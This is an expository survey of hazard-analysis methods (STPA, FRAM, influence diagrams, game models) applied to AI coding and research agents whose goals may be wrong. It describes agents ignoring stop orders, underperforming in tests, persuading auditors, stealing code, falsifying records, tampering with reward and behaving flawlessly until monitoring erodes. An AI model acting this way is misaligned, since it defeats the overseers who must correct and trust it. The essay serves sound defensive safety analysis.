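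Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems: a simple statistical model that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a system trained by reinforcement learning, and a text-to-image generator. They found that the steps worked with a few adaptations. More recent analyses look at AI agents that work inside the companies that build them, where an agent with a wrong goal can affect the company's own code. Carlucci and colleagues give the fullest example, a coding agent at an imaginary company based on what AI developers publish about their safeguards.

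### The four steps on a coding agent

STPA begins with *losses*, outcomes that stakeholders refuse to accept. Carlucci and colleagues list six, including the loss of intellectual property and the loss of human control over the company's code or infrastructure. The analyst then lists the *hazards*, states of the system that lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. Carlucci and colleagues list eight for the coding agent, including having more permissions than its task needs and working faster than its overseers can detect a problem and step in.

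Negating each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the agent has only the permissions that its task needs". Carlucci and colleagues add two more constraints per hazard, one for detecting and correcting it before it does harm and one for recovering afterwards. A fault tree doesn't cover recovery, because it ends at the top event.

The second step is to draw a diagram of who commands whom and what feedback each controller gets. Here a safety and security team oversees the software engineers, the engineers direct the agent, and the agent changes the company's code. The safety team can also act on the agent directly. The agent is therefore both a controller and something people control.

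In the third step, the analyst goes through the commands one by one and looks for unsafe control actions. Carlucci and colleagues find 22 unsafe control actions among seven commands. Six of them show the range:

| Controller | Command | How it becomes unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | End the agent's session | The agent has already refused several instructions by the time the engineer acts |
| Engineer | Change the agent's permissions | The engineer leaves in place permissions that the task does not need |
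| Safety team | End the agent's session | The team acts after the agent has produced something harmful |
| Safety team | Replace the agent's output with a trusted model's | The team does this when the output is normal |
| Agent | Write code | The code contains security weaknesses |
| Agent | Run commands | The commands go beyond the assigned task |

Stopping an agent that is working normally also counts as unsafe, because it can interrupt a job after the agent has deleted the old files but before it has written the new ones. A false alarm makes people less willing to act on the next alarm.

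The fourth step is to explain each unsafe control action with *loss scenarios*. The controller may decide badly despite having good information, or it may have bad information. A correct command may also never arrive, or arrive and have no effect. A language model drafted about 250 scenarios for the coding agent. After an independent check, a second instance of the model sorted them into general patterns, and the final table lists 35. Some involve a breakdown, such as a broken connection between the safety team and the agent, but many do not. For example, an engineer may stop checking the agent's work because it has always been good, or two people may each assume that the other is watching.

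### Safeguards that lag behind the model

Carlucci and colleagues analyse one hazard, H-4, in detail. It exists when a company has not adjusted its safeguards to what its model can actually do or to how independently the model works. This can happen even if neither the model nor the safeguards are faulty. For example, a weekly review may be enough for an agent that suggests a few lines of code at a time, but not for one that works alone all day.

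The unsafe control action linked to H-4 is that the safety team ends the agent's session too late. In one scenario, the team recognizes the danger but has to wait for the company's decision process. In another, the warning is stuck in a queue. Developers that publish a figure report that a person sees a suspicious session about 30 minutes after it ends.

Suppose, optimistically, that the alert reaches a person 30 minutes after the agent's first suspicious action, and that deciding to stop the agent takes another 30 minutes. An agent that acts once every three seconds will have taken 1,200 more actions by then. If the company replaces it with a model that works twice as fast, the number rises to 2,400, even though the alarms and procedures have not changed.

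The constraints for H-4 require the company to keep its safeguards matched to the model. If the safeguards fall behind, the company has to notice and either strengthen them or restrict the model. If harm has already happened, the company has to stop the model, check everything it did, and keep it switched off until new safeguards have passed a test.

Noticing the mismatch is the difficult part, because it requires the company to know what the model can do, and METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol showed how uncertain that can be. A model might also perform below its ability in tests, by accident or on purpose.

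H-4 can occur without a wrong goal, since a well-meaning agent can also make mistakes faster than anyone can catch them. But H-4 makes a wrong goal more dangerous. In the clinic's fault tree, the clinic loses power when a wrong goal combines with enough reach and inadequate safeguards. In H-4, the agent's reach has grown and nobody has changed the safeguards.

### Where a wrong goal appears in the diagram

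If the analyst draws the agent as the controller of the codebase, a wrong goal belongs inside the controller, because Leveson lists a goal among the things every controller needs. In the fourth step, the analyst asks why the agent would write harmful code even with correct information. One answer is that the harmful code serves its goal, and the remedy is to change the objective or the training.

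Carlucci and colleagues make little use of this answer. The closest of their 35 patterns is a learned habit of putting the completion of a task ahead of an order to stop, which they connect with code that the agent writes too early or after somebody has cancelled the task. For code with security weaknesses, the only pattern they give is excessive trust based on past performance. A few patterns describe an agent that works around a restriction or acts quickly before a shutdown, but not why it would do so. The gap may exist partly because the researchers set out to look beyond misalignment in the model, and partly because a language model drafted the scenarios. An analyst who wants to cover wrong goals has to add them deliberately.

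In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, the AI is instead part of the process that a human operator controls. A wrong goal then appears in two places. The first is the operator's process model. The operator believes that the AI pursues a certain goal, but the developers rewarded something slightly different, or the AI learned another goal in training, and the tests did not reveal the difference. An AI that recognizes a test may also behave well until the test is over. The second is the process itself, where the AI carries out commands only when they don't interfere with its own goal, so an order to stop may have no effect.

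In one of the framework's examples, an AI that obeys selectively counts as a failure of the *human's* process model. This classification is useful to the operator, who cannot retrain the AI but can stop relying on it. It is also a little unfair, because an operator whose tests cannot distinguish a right goal from a wrong one has no way to correct their beliefs about the AI.

At the power site, the two diagrams lead to different repairs. The supplier needs the diagram in which the controller switches customers on and off, where the repair is an objective that includes the clinic. The owner needs the one in which the owner supervises the controller. There, the problem is that the owner believes the clinic is safe and nobody checks at night, and the repair is a meter on the clinic's line that sends its readings directly to the owner. The framework mostly helps the owner, because it does not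 attempt to solve alignment and its one detailed diagram has a human controller.

An AI can disobey a command without being at fault. The framework includes an AI that refuses a command because it understands the system better than the operator does and sees that obeying would be dangerous. In a control diagram, this looks the same as an AI that refuses because it has the wrong goal, since in both cases a person gives a command and the process does not respond. The analyst can tell them apart only by asking what the system is supposed to do.

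### Pressure and persuasion

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, analyzes a research agent that may be trying to send its employer's secret code to outsiders. He starts from a published outline of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and looks for ways the safeguards in it could fail to work. He lists 18 hazards but completes the analysis for only one, the transfer of sensitive data to outsiders.

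In one scenario, the staff detect an attempted theft but delay the shutdown because the agent is doing urgent research. They tell themselves that closer monitoring will be enough. The security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers, and the attempt succeeds. The agent does nothing to prevent its shutdown. In June 2026, staff at OpenAI advised that a test could continue after a security alarm, a few weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The comparison is useful even if the published accounts don't show the same commercial motive, because in both cases nobody was required to stop the work after a warning.

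In another scenario, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve suspicious work. Mylius identifies a technical cause, that the auditor sees persuasive text written by the agent, and a human cause, that people can be persuaded. Rotating the auditors and adding a second check on their decisions would each help. In a third scenario, an ordinary software bug leaves the agent with memories it should have lost between tasks.

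Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss. His evidence is limited, because the outline he started from was not meant to be exhaustive, and any careful second look would probably have added something. He accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. The analysis does show that the agent's goal, the managers' deadlines and a software bug all fit into one diagram.

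### Reading safety policies as a control diagram

Outsiders cannot inspect an AI company's control structure, but they can read its published policies. Carlucci and colleagues analysed such documents with System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a relative of STPA for systems that exist only as a description. They used developers' safety frameworks and reports, along with the laws that apply to developers, to build a 21-row table. Each row has a controller, a command, the process it controls and the feedback the controller receives. They recorded a gap where the sources did not name one of these.

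The analysis produced about 50 findings. The sources describe the everyday safeguards in detail, including access controls, monitoring and code review, but contain much less about who sets the rules. Four important tasks have no named person or team:

- keeping the rules on the model's access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and summarizing it every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model, or switching to a weaker one
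- reporting incidents to the regulator

The same is true of the policies behind the everyday safeguards. Code reviewers can approve each permission change separately without anyone noticing how much the permissions have grown in total.

Carlucci and colleagues also find that a senior safety officer can approve the temporary use of a model before a full audit, but nobody has the matching power to withdraw it. Their table weakens this claim, because it also gives the safety officer decisions that "authorise or restrict" deployment. The gap seems to be that nobody can withdraw a model already in use.

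Something missing from the published record may still exist inside the company. But California law already requires the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, so outsiders can reasonably expect to find out who produces them.

### Disasters without a trigger

Analysts have to state in each box of a fault tree when the fault occurs, but some losses don't occur at a particular moment. A series of cost savings gradually removed the safety margin at Bhopal, and people could lose control of an AI system just as gradually.

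Carlucci and colleagues study this type of loss with the *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel described in a 2012 book. The analyst draws activities instead of controllers and notes up to six things about each: what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what it uses up, what regulates it and how much time it has. The output of one activity often starts or regulates another. The analyst then supposes that several activities are at the poor end of their normal range at once, and follows the effects through the connections to see how a loss could occur without any activity failing.

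For the coding agent, the most important pattern is drift, in which decisions that are each reasonable all weaken the safeguards. The people who set the company's policies regulate the engineers, the agent, the code review and the monitoring. Under pressure to work faster, they grant exceptions to the permission rules, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while the agent writes more and more code.

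FRAM produces no numbers, but an invented example shows how declines in several checks combine. Suppose that three independent checks each miss one dangerous change in ten, so that one in 1,000 gets past all three. If each check starts to miss three in ten, 27 in 1,000 get through. Each check still catches 70 per cent, which may not alarm the person responsible for it, but the company now lets through 27 times as many dangerous changes.

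The other three patterns are more specific. When the company installs a new model, safeguards tuned to the old one can become inadequate, which is a sudden form of H-4. As the agent writes more of the company's tests and documentation, people come to judge its work by its own habits. Because the reviewer reads the agent's explanation together with the code, they tend to confirm the explanation instead of checking the code independently.

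These patterns are plausible, but nobody has yet confirmed them with data from a company. Hollnagel's method is meant for work as people actually do it, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how the work is supposed to go. They dropped two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and one because it was ordinary software maintenance. To test the rest, they suggest that companies track how much of the agents' work the monitoring covers, how long it takes to act on an alert, how much new code each reviewer handles, and the number and age of exceptions to the permissions. An auditor would get the full figures in confidence, and the public would get summaries, because the details could help an attacker.

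A larger version of this worry is *gradual disempowerment*, in which people come to depend on AI systems so heavily that they lose the ability to direct them, without a sudden takeover. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization* describes several ways this could happen. People may know they should take a system offline but refuse because a business or public service depends on it. They may also relax a safeguard because there has been no accident, when they have only been lucky.

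Suppose the power site's controller has a good goal. Over five years, the owner lets the operators go and nobody updates the manual procedures. The off switch still works, but nobody presses it because that would black out the clinic. Then the supplier installs an update that gives the controller a wrong goal. An investigator could name the update as the trigger, but the owner had lost control of the site long before. The framework follows Leveson in warning against repairing only the trigger, because the controls would still be weak when the next one came.

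STPA can handle this case because its hazards are system states, which an analyst can identify without saying when they will arise. One of the eight hazards for the coding agent is that the company comes to depend on it in ways that prevent a safe shutdown. At the power site, the matching constraint could be that staff must be able to run the site for a week without the controller and demonstrate this once a year.

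A whole society is harder to analyze. Nobody is in charge of how much an economy depends on AI, so the analyst has no controller to put at the top of the diagram. The framework lists systems without a single controller among the cases it does not yet cover. It also notes that governments may disagree about what the limits should be, and companies in one country may fail to coordinate.

### Comparisons with older methods

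Leveson considers STPA much more effective than the older methods for complex systems that rely on software, but she acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist. The one she rates most highly compares STPA with a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a design and asks what would happen if the flow, pressure or another condition differed from what the designers intended.

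By her account, Kamran Jamal and colleagues published the comparison in 2022. It concerned a system that removes carbon dioxide at a fertilizer plant. Before the plant opened, an expert HAZOP team produced 436 recommended actions. A hydrogen fire later broke out, partly because the design did not require a gas supply valve to close when another unit, the methanator, shut down. None of the recommended actions covered this. An STPA team identified this flaw without knowing about the fire, using only information from before the plant opened. It had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and less than half the time. Both teams included experts with over ten years' experience of their method.

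This is good evidence that STPA can find a dangerous gap in a real design that a large expert study has missed, but much weaker evidence that STPA is better in general. The HAZOP had already missed the cause of the fire when the STPA team started, so HAZOP could at best have tied on this measure. A fair test would need some plants where STPA had gone first and missed something. One of the authors also appears to be John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson. She gives no count of the STPA team's own recommendations, so it is unclear how many would have been a waste of effort.

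Thomas also co-wrote a report on a trial at Google, which Mylius cites as evidence that STPA need not be expensive. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and correcting them would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The trial did not compare STPA with another method, so it shows that the analysis was worth doing but not that a fault tree would have done worse.

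Leveson's paper tests STPA only against HAZOP. Williams and Clark added unsafe control actions to the fault tree of an imaginary feedwater system and found many more minimal cut sets. But they were extending the fault tree, not offering an alternative to it, and their count does not show how many of the added combinations could happen in a real plant.

None of the analyses of AI agents includes a fault tree of the same system, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization* does not claim that its framework is the best. An analyst could easily add "the safety team stops the agent too late" to a fault tree and draw its causes beneath it. An experiment could test whether analysts working only with fault trees would think of that event, by giving the same coding agent to separate teams, one of them using only fault trees.

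### What the diagram leaves out

STPA gives no probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues also decline to rank their findings, because a ranking based on public documents would look more precise than it is. A manager who reads their analysis therefore gets 22 unsafe control actions in no particular order. Mylius suggests starting with the losses that matter most, which ranks the problems by severity but not by likelihood.

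Mylius also answers the objection that the method is subjective, arguing that expert judgement may be the best approach available when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. This argument is convincing for estimating the chance that an agent has a wrong goal, but less so for assessing the safeguards, since red-team results would help the manager decide which problem to fix first.

Results also vary between analysts. Mylius studied agents similar to those studied by Carlucci and colleagues, and both analyses list six losses, but only four match. Mylius lists 18 hazards and Carlucci and colleagues list eight. His diagrams include 14 people, programs and other entities, compared with four in theirs. Part of the difference comes from his narrower focus on code theft. Carlucci and colleagues expect such variation and argue that the method at least makes the analyst's judgements visible.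 Fault trees have the same weakness, since two analysts will get the same minimal cut sets only if they think of the same events.

A more basic difficulty is that engineers developed control loops for processes that do not pursue goals. A boiler may overheat and its thermometer may break, but the boiler does not time its overheating to coincide with the broken thermometer. Leveson says that STPA treats intentional and unintentional causes alike, because the analyst only has to identify scenarios that lead to a loss. That works for listing scenarios, since "the safety team receives a false report" belongs on the list whether the cause is a bad cable or an agent that lies. But the two causes need different remedies, because adding a second cable can fix a bad connection, while a second report from the same agent would be no more reliable than the first.

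*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization* compares controlling an AI system to running an organization. Engineers have already applied STPA to organizations, where a chief executive controls thousands of people who together know far more than any one person and sometimes deceive their superiors. The analogy is fair up to a point, but the paper acknowledges that AI systems may differ in speed, in how hard they optimize and in how widely they can deceive. It leaves open whether STPA could apply to an AI far more capable than people. If no control structure could contain such a system, the analysis might still be useful by persuading its designers not to build it.

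FRAM depends even more heavily on good faith, because its analysts assume that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an agent which adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate this assumption. Such an agent could cause the drift by working faultlessly for months, which would give the company good reasons to remove alarms and grant exceptions. It could then wait to act until enough safeguards were gone.

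## Models in which the AI system makes choices

A fault tree gives each branch a fixed probability. That suits a valve, but not a controller that compares its options and adapts to its monitoring, because its chance of getting past the safeguards changes whenever the owner changes them.

Suppose the power site's controller saves money whenever the clinic spends an hour without power, and that it has two ways to bring this about. It can disconnect the clinic and record the outage honestly, which works 1 per cent of the time because the operator occasionally overlooks an entry. It can also leave the clinic off the list of outages, which works 20 per cent of the time. An analyst who doesn't know which method the controller will use may split the probability evenly:

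0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.105

The tree therefore predicts that 10.5 per cent of attempts succeed, but a controller that picks the method with the better odds succeeds 20 per cent of the time.

The owner now installs a meter that the controller cannot edit, which cuts the success rate of a falsified list to 0.5 per cent. The tree still assumes an even split between falsified lists and honest records, so it predicts a success rate of 0.75 per cent. But the controller switches to honest records and succeeds 1 per cent of the time.

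A better estimate of the split would not solve the problem, because the tree averages the success rates while the controller gets the highest of them. To match the controller, the tree has to put all the probability on the falsified list before the meter and all of it on the honest record after it. An analyst who had worked out the correct split for the old site would predict 0.5 per cent for the new one, half the true figure.

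This can change which safeguard looks best. Suppose the owner could pay someone the price of the meter to phone the clinic regularly, which would bring the figure for both methods down to 0.8 per cent.

| What the owner buys | Honest record works | Falsified list works | Tree with an even split | Controller that chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 20% | 10.5% | 20% |
| Meter | 1% | 0.5% | 0.75% | 1% |
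| Phone calls | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The tree favours the meter, but the phone calls protect the clinic better.

### Diagrams of an agent's incentives

The table lists two methods because the example includes only two. At a real site, the analyst first has to discover what the controller could gain by influencing. A *causal influence diagram* helps with this. It has three types of node, joined by arrows that show what causes what:

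- a *decision node*, for a choice that the agent makes
- a *utility node*, for what the agent maximizes
- a *chance node*, for anything else that matters, such as the weather or a user's opinions

An arrow into a decision node shows information that the agent has when it decides. Decision analysts traditionally drew influence diagrams to help people choose well. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use them in the opposite direction, to predict what a system will do if training makes it good at maximizing a given objective. (They call the chance nodes "structure nodes".)

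They define an *instrumental control incentive*, which exists when an agent can raise its utility by influencing a particular variable. To check for one, take the agent's best decision and imagine that a single variable X had the value it would have had under some other decision, d, while the agent's decision stayed the same. There is an incentive to control X if, for every optimal way of deciding,

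E[U, with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

where E[U] is the expected utility. Suppose that the controller earns one point if the clinic stays disconnected and none if the operator reconnects it. Before the owner installs the meter, falsifying the list earns 0.2 points on average. If the list alone were honest, the controller would earn 0.01, so it has an incentive to control the list.

An analyst can often rule out such an incentive from the diagram alone, without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a diagram with one decision, the AI system can have an incentive to control X only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility node. If there is such a chain, some numbers that fit the diagram produce the incentive, though the actual numbers may not.

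The main example is a system that recommends posts and earns its reward from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect what the user clicks on. Opinions therefore lie on a causal chain from the choice of posts to the reward, and the system may earn more reward by making users more emotional and so more predictable. The designers can break the chain by basing the reward on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. This works only if that model did not learn from users whose opinions the posts had already changed.

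The same method can show a misspecified reward. Here is the cost-cutting controller:

```
D (decision): the controller's orders
  ├──> clinic's supply
  └──> outage list ──> operator's response ──> clinic's supply

clinic's supply
  ├──> running costs ──> U (utility): savings score
  └──> patients' welfare
```

The score is misspecified because no arrow leads to it from the patients' welfare. The outage list and the operator's response both lie on a chain from D to U, so according to the test the controller may gain by manipulating them. The patients' welfare is not on such a chain, so the controller harms the patients as a side effect, whereas it falsifies the list as a means to an end. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention so that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve utility. By that definition the controller intends to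 mislead the operator but not to harm anybody.

In this diagram, the supplier's repair adds an arrow from the patients' welfare to the score, and the owner's meter removes the arrow from the controller to the list. The test would still mark the meter's readings, because the controller's switching affects them. The test does not show that the readings are much harder to manipulate than the list was. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of incentives.

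The reward can also be a node that the agent influences. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simulated agent that earns reward for pushing diamonds into a goal area and loses reward for pushing rocks there. One square of the floor changes the reward rule. The survey distinguishes the rule the designers intended from the rule currently in force, and an ordinary learning agent may gain by going to that square. An agent may also change its reward by influencing the users who train a learned reward model. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, used these diagrams to find designs in which tampering no longer helps the agent.

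Researchers still use the diagrams. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses them to state the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows.

For the power site, a diagram has two advantages over a fault tree. It includes the score, so a change in the objective changes the analysis, and it leads the analyst to the outage list without anyone having to imagine a dishonest controller. But the analyst still has to know that the operator relies on the list, because the test covers only the arrows somebody has drawn. The method also works much better for goal misspecification than for goal misgeneralisation. The storm-warning controller had a sound training objective but learned a different goal, so a diagram of that objective would wrongly show it protecting the clinic in a heatwave.

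### When the defender moves first

The site owner also makes decisions. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Koller and Milch with extending influence diagrams to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities, which allows a diagram to represent a game.

In the type of game that suits safeguards, the defender moves first and the attacker sees the defences before acting. Economists call this a *Stackelberg game*. The analyst solves it backwards, by working out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then choosing the defence whose response does the least harm. If the attacker's aim is to do as much damage as possible, the defender chooses d to achieve

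min over d of [ max over a of damage(d, a) ]

where a is the attack. For the clinic, this means taking the higher success rate in each row of the table and choosing the row where it is lowest, which gives the phone calls.

*A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) works through a small case. An attacker who finds a system undefended does best by attacking, for a payoff of 60. If he finds it defended, he does best by staying away, for a payoff of 0. The defender should therefore defend, which reduces the probability of an attack to zero. An analyst who had assumed a fixed probability of attack would have missed this benefit.

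Assuming that the attacker sees the defences is cautious. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) justifies this assumption by Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should be secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The assumption is reasonable for a controller that has operated beside the same safeguards for months.

A game can also show how an improvement leaves the defender worse off. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which a defender has to guess a hidden fact and an attacker chooses between two moves, L and R. When the defender has no help, the attacker chooses R and the defender gets a payoff of 3. The defender then acquires an AI system that shares the defender's goal and privately reveals the hidden fact. The attacker anticipates this and switches to L, which lowers the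 defender's payoff to 2. The AI system's information is correct and useful, so a fault tree of the defender's system would show one fewer source of error.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts argued over the same problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessed the risk of terrorists releasing any of 28 biological agents. It used a large event tree whose branches included the choice of target, the choice of agent and the medical response. Experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' decisions as well as for the physical events.

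A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, severely criticized the method in a 2008 report. It accepted random variables for natural disasters but called it a fundamental problem to represent terrorists' decisions only in this way. In its view, the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action should be "an output of analysis, not an input". DHS had based its probabilities on past events, but terrorists plan ahead and adjust their tactics to any weakness they see. The committee advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it.

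The committee based that verdict partly on the terrorists' behaviour, but also on mathematical mistakes that had corrupted the results and on models more detailed than the data could support. It still supported the use of trees, recommending models of intelligent adversaries "in addition to using event trees".

*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the same National Academies report, describes three alternatives. The simplest keeps most of the DHS tree but makes each terrorist decision a node that takes the branch with the highest expected damage. The second is a three-stage optimization in which the government invests in defences, the terrorists observe them and attack, and the government then limits the damage using only what it bought in the first stage, such as vaccine. The third is a game-theoretic model.

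The simplest change to the clinic's fault tree would be to replace the even split with "whichever method works more often". The rest of the tree could stay as it was.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, argue that the older tools, including event trees, are still useful. They calculate risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times its consequences. They argue that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between a terrorist and an earthquake.

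Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker can read the estimate. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood and publish the list. An attacker who avoids the top two because the defender is ready for them, and the bottom two because they are too hard, will choose the third, so publishing the ranking makes it wrong. If the attacker instead chooses whichever attack the experts rate most likely to succeed, a random ranking would be just as accurate as theirs.

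Keeping the estimate secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may learn something the defender doesn't know. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B a 60 per cent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one of them to 100,000, or from each to 200,000. An attacker with no further information chooses B, so the defender should concentrate on B, which saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for defending against both.

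Now suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it will, and otherwise the attacker tries A. Concentrating on B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but spreading the money now saves

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The success rates are the same in both versions. Only the attacker's information has changed, and the best defence has changed with it.

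Brown and Cox show convincingly that assuming a fixed chance of attack can lead a defender to buy the wrong protection. But they accept that the traditional logic of probability seems sound for a single decision-maker, and they use probabilities themselves after describing how the attacker decides. All their numerical examples are hypothetical. They claim that expert forecasts of adversaries' actions tend to be slightly worse than random guesses, but they rely on a book about political judgement, not a test of terrorism estimates. Ezell and colleagues are right that an analyst can hold a coherent probability about an attacker's choice, but it is a mistake to keep that probability after changing the defences.

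In 2010 another review, the National Academies' *The Path Forward*, recommended as a compromise that DHS keep its formula of threat, vulnerability and consequence while "fully appreciating the complexity" of each term when applied to terrorism.

### When nobody knows the goal

Both sides of that dispute could assume roughly what the attacker wanted. The 2008 committee assumed that terrorists try to maximize whatever the defender tries to minimize, and cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual as evidence. A supplier can show an analyst the objective it used in training, but the controller may have learned a different goal, which no document describes.

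The analyst could still assume the worst about the attacker's aim. The committee notes that if the attacker has some other aim, the defender does better than the model predicts. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game model of how to release powerful AI systems, makes the same assumption and describes its result as an upper limit on harm, since a real attacker has costs and would attack less.

Modelling the controller as hostile gives an upper limit on harm but does not show where to spend money on protection. A hostile controller at the power site would do the most damage by blacking out the town centre, so the owner might spend the whole budget there. The cost-cutting controller has no reason to touch the town centre and disconnects the clinic at the end of the line. The owner suffers less harm than the model predicted, but more than if the money had gone to protecting the clinic. If the controller's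 permissions cover the whole town, a hostile controller could do so much damage that an owner relying on the model would probably not install one.

The other assumption is that the agent chooses well. Occasional mistakes make little difference in the clinic example. Before the owner installs the meter, a controller that picks the better method nine times out of ten succeeds in 18.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for one that always picks it. A controller that chooses at random succeeds in 10.5 per cent, so the tree with an even split describes that controller correctly.

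A game model can miss an attack if it assumes the wrong goal for the AI system. A model that assumed the goal of OpenAI's agents was the test score would have predicted no attack on Hugging Face, since most of them already had acceptable answers.

### Averaging over possible goals

*Adversarial risk analysis* treats an unknown goal as another uncertain quantity. In *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019), the defender assigns probability distributions to the attacker's possible utilities and beliefs. A Monte Carlo simulation draws from these distributions and finds the attacker's best attack for each draw. The defender takes the share of draws that lead to a given attack as the probability of that attack, and repeats the calculation for each possible defence.

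*Insider threat modeling* (2019) applies the approach to attackers inside an organization, whose position resembles that of an AI agent with access to its owner's systems. It also shows why the method is needed, since the defender typically does not know the attacker's utilities and probabilities.

Suppose the power site's analyst considers three possible goals for the controller. There is a 90 per cent chance that it has the right goal and never disconnects the clinic, a 6 per cent chance that it cuts costs by any method, and a 4 per cent chance that it cuts costs but keeps honest records, because its training heavily penalized false ones. The owner can afford either the meter or an alarm that rings for every outage on the list, so that the operator never overlooks one.

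| What the owner buys | Cuts costs by any method | Cuts costs, honest records | Average over all three goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 1% | 1.24% |
| Meter | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Alarm | 20% | 0% | 1.20% |

Averaging corrects the error in the fault tree. Once the meter is in place, the chance that the controller falsifies the list falls from 6 per cent to zero, because the model recalculates the controller's choice. If the analyst had kept the old 6 and 4 per cent as fixed branch probabilities, the estimate with the meter would have been 0.07 per cent.

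The averages are only as accurate as the guessed probabilities behind them. If the two wrong goals are ten times less likely than the analyst thinks, every figure in the last column is ten times too high. The choice of safeguard is less sensitive to these guesses. The alarm is the better choice only if a cost-cutter that keeps honest records is more than 19 times as likely as one that will use any method, so an owner who doubts that the ratio is that high can buy the meter.

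This reassurance covers only the goals in the table. Suppose the controller has learned to avoid switching because switching wears out the equipment. It then ignores the operator's order to reconnect the clinic. The operator already knows about the outage, so neither the meter nor the alarm makes any difference. The analyst never thought of this goal, so it has a weight of zero, and running the simulation longer will not reveal it. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) explains that the defender still has to assume the general form of the attacker's utility function before making any part of it random.

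A more cautious method lists the possible goals without weighting them. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss over a set of possibilities, which in the table is the meter, at 1 per cent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* presents its types of attacker as a "stress menu" without estimating how likely each is. It also lists the offensive ability that AI gives an attacker among the unknowns. Listing goals avoids invented weights, but the list, like an average, can omit the goal that matters.

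Recent work in economics applies averaging directly to AI systems whose goals are unknown. In *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), a designer decides how much patient information to give an AI system that may be either fully aligned with the designer or exactly opposed. The system then reports how the information relates to the need for treatment. Its report must agree with what the designer already knows, so it cannot lie about the overall rate of need.

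In their opening example, 40 per cent of patients need a risky treatment, and an additional attribute divides the population into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. Treating a patient has a payoff of 1 if the patient needs it and −1 if not. Without the AI system, the designer treats nobody, for a payoff of 0. At best, the attribute identifies exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI system reports this, for an average payoff of 0.4 per patient. At worst, a hostile system claims that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This agrees with the known 40 per cent, so the designer treats the whole larger group. In fact nobody in that group needs treatment, and the average payoff is −0.6.

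If w is the weight that the designer puts on the worst case, using the system is worth

0.4 × (1 − w) − 0.6 × w = 0.4 − w

If these are the only two options, the designer should use the system when w is below 0.4. More generally, Fudenberg and Liang prove that a designer who puts enough weight on the worst case should give the system no information.

The two types, a perfect ally and an enemy, are extremes. A cost-cutting controller falls between them, and for such goals the payoff lies between the best and worst cases. The designer still has to choose w, which is as hard to measure as the chance of a wrong goal.

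The model is more useful for showing how to limit the system's influence. Suppose that 25 per cent of patients need treatment, and the designer gives the system only an attribute that separates 1 per cent of the population from the other 99. The system can falsely claim that everyone in the small group needs treatment. It cannot claim that most of the large group does, because that would contradict the known 25 per cent. The designer therefore never treats the large group, and the system, whatever its goal, can cause unnecessary treatment for at most 1 per cent of the population.
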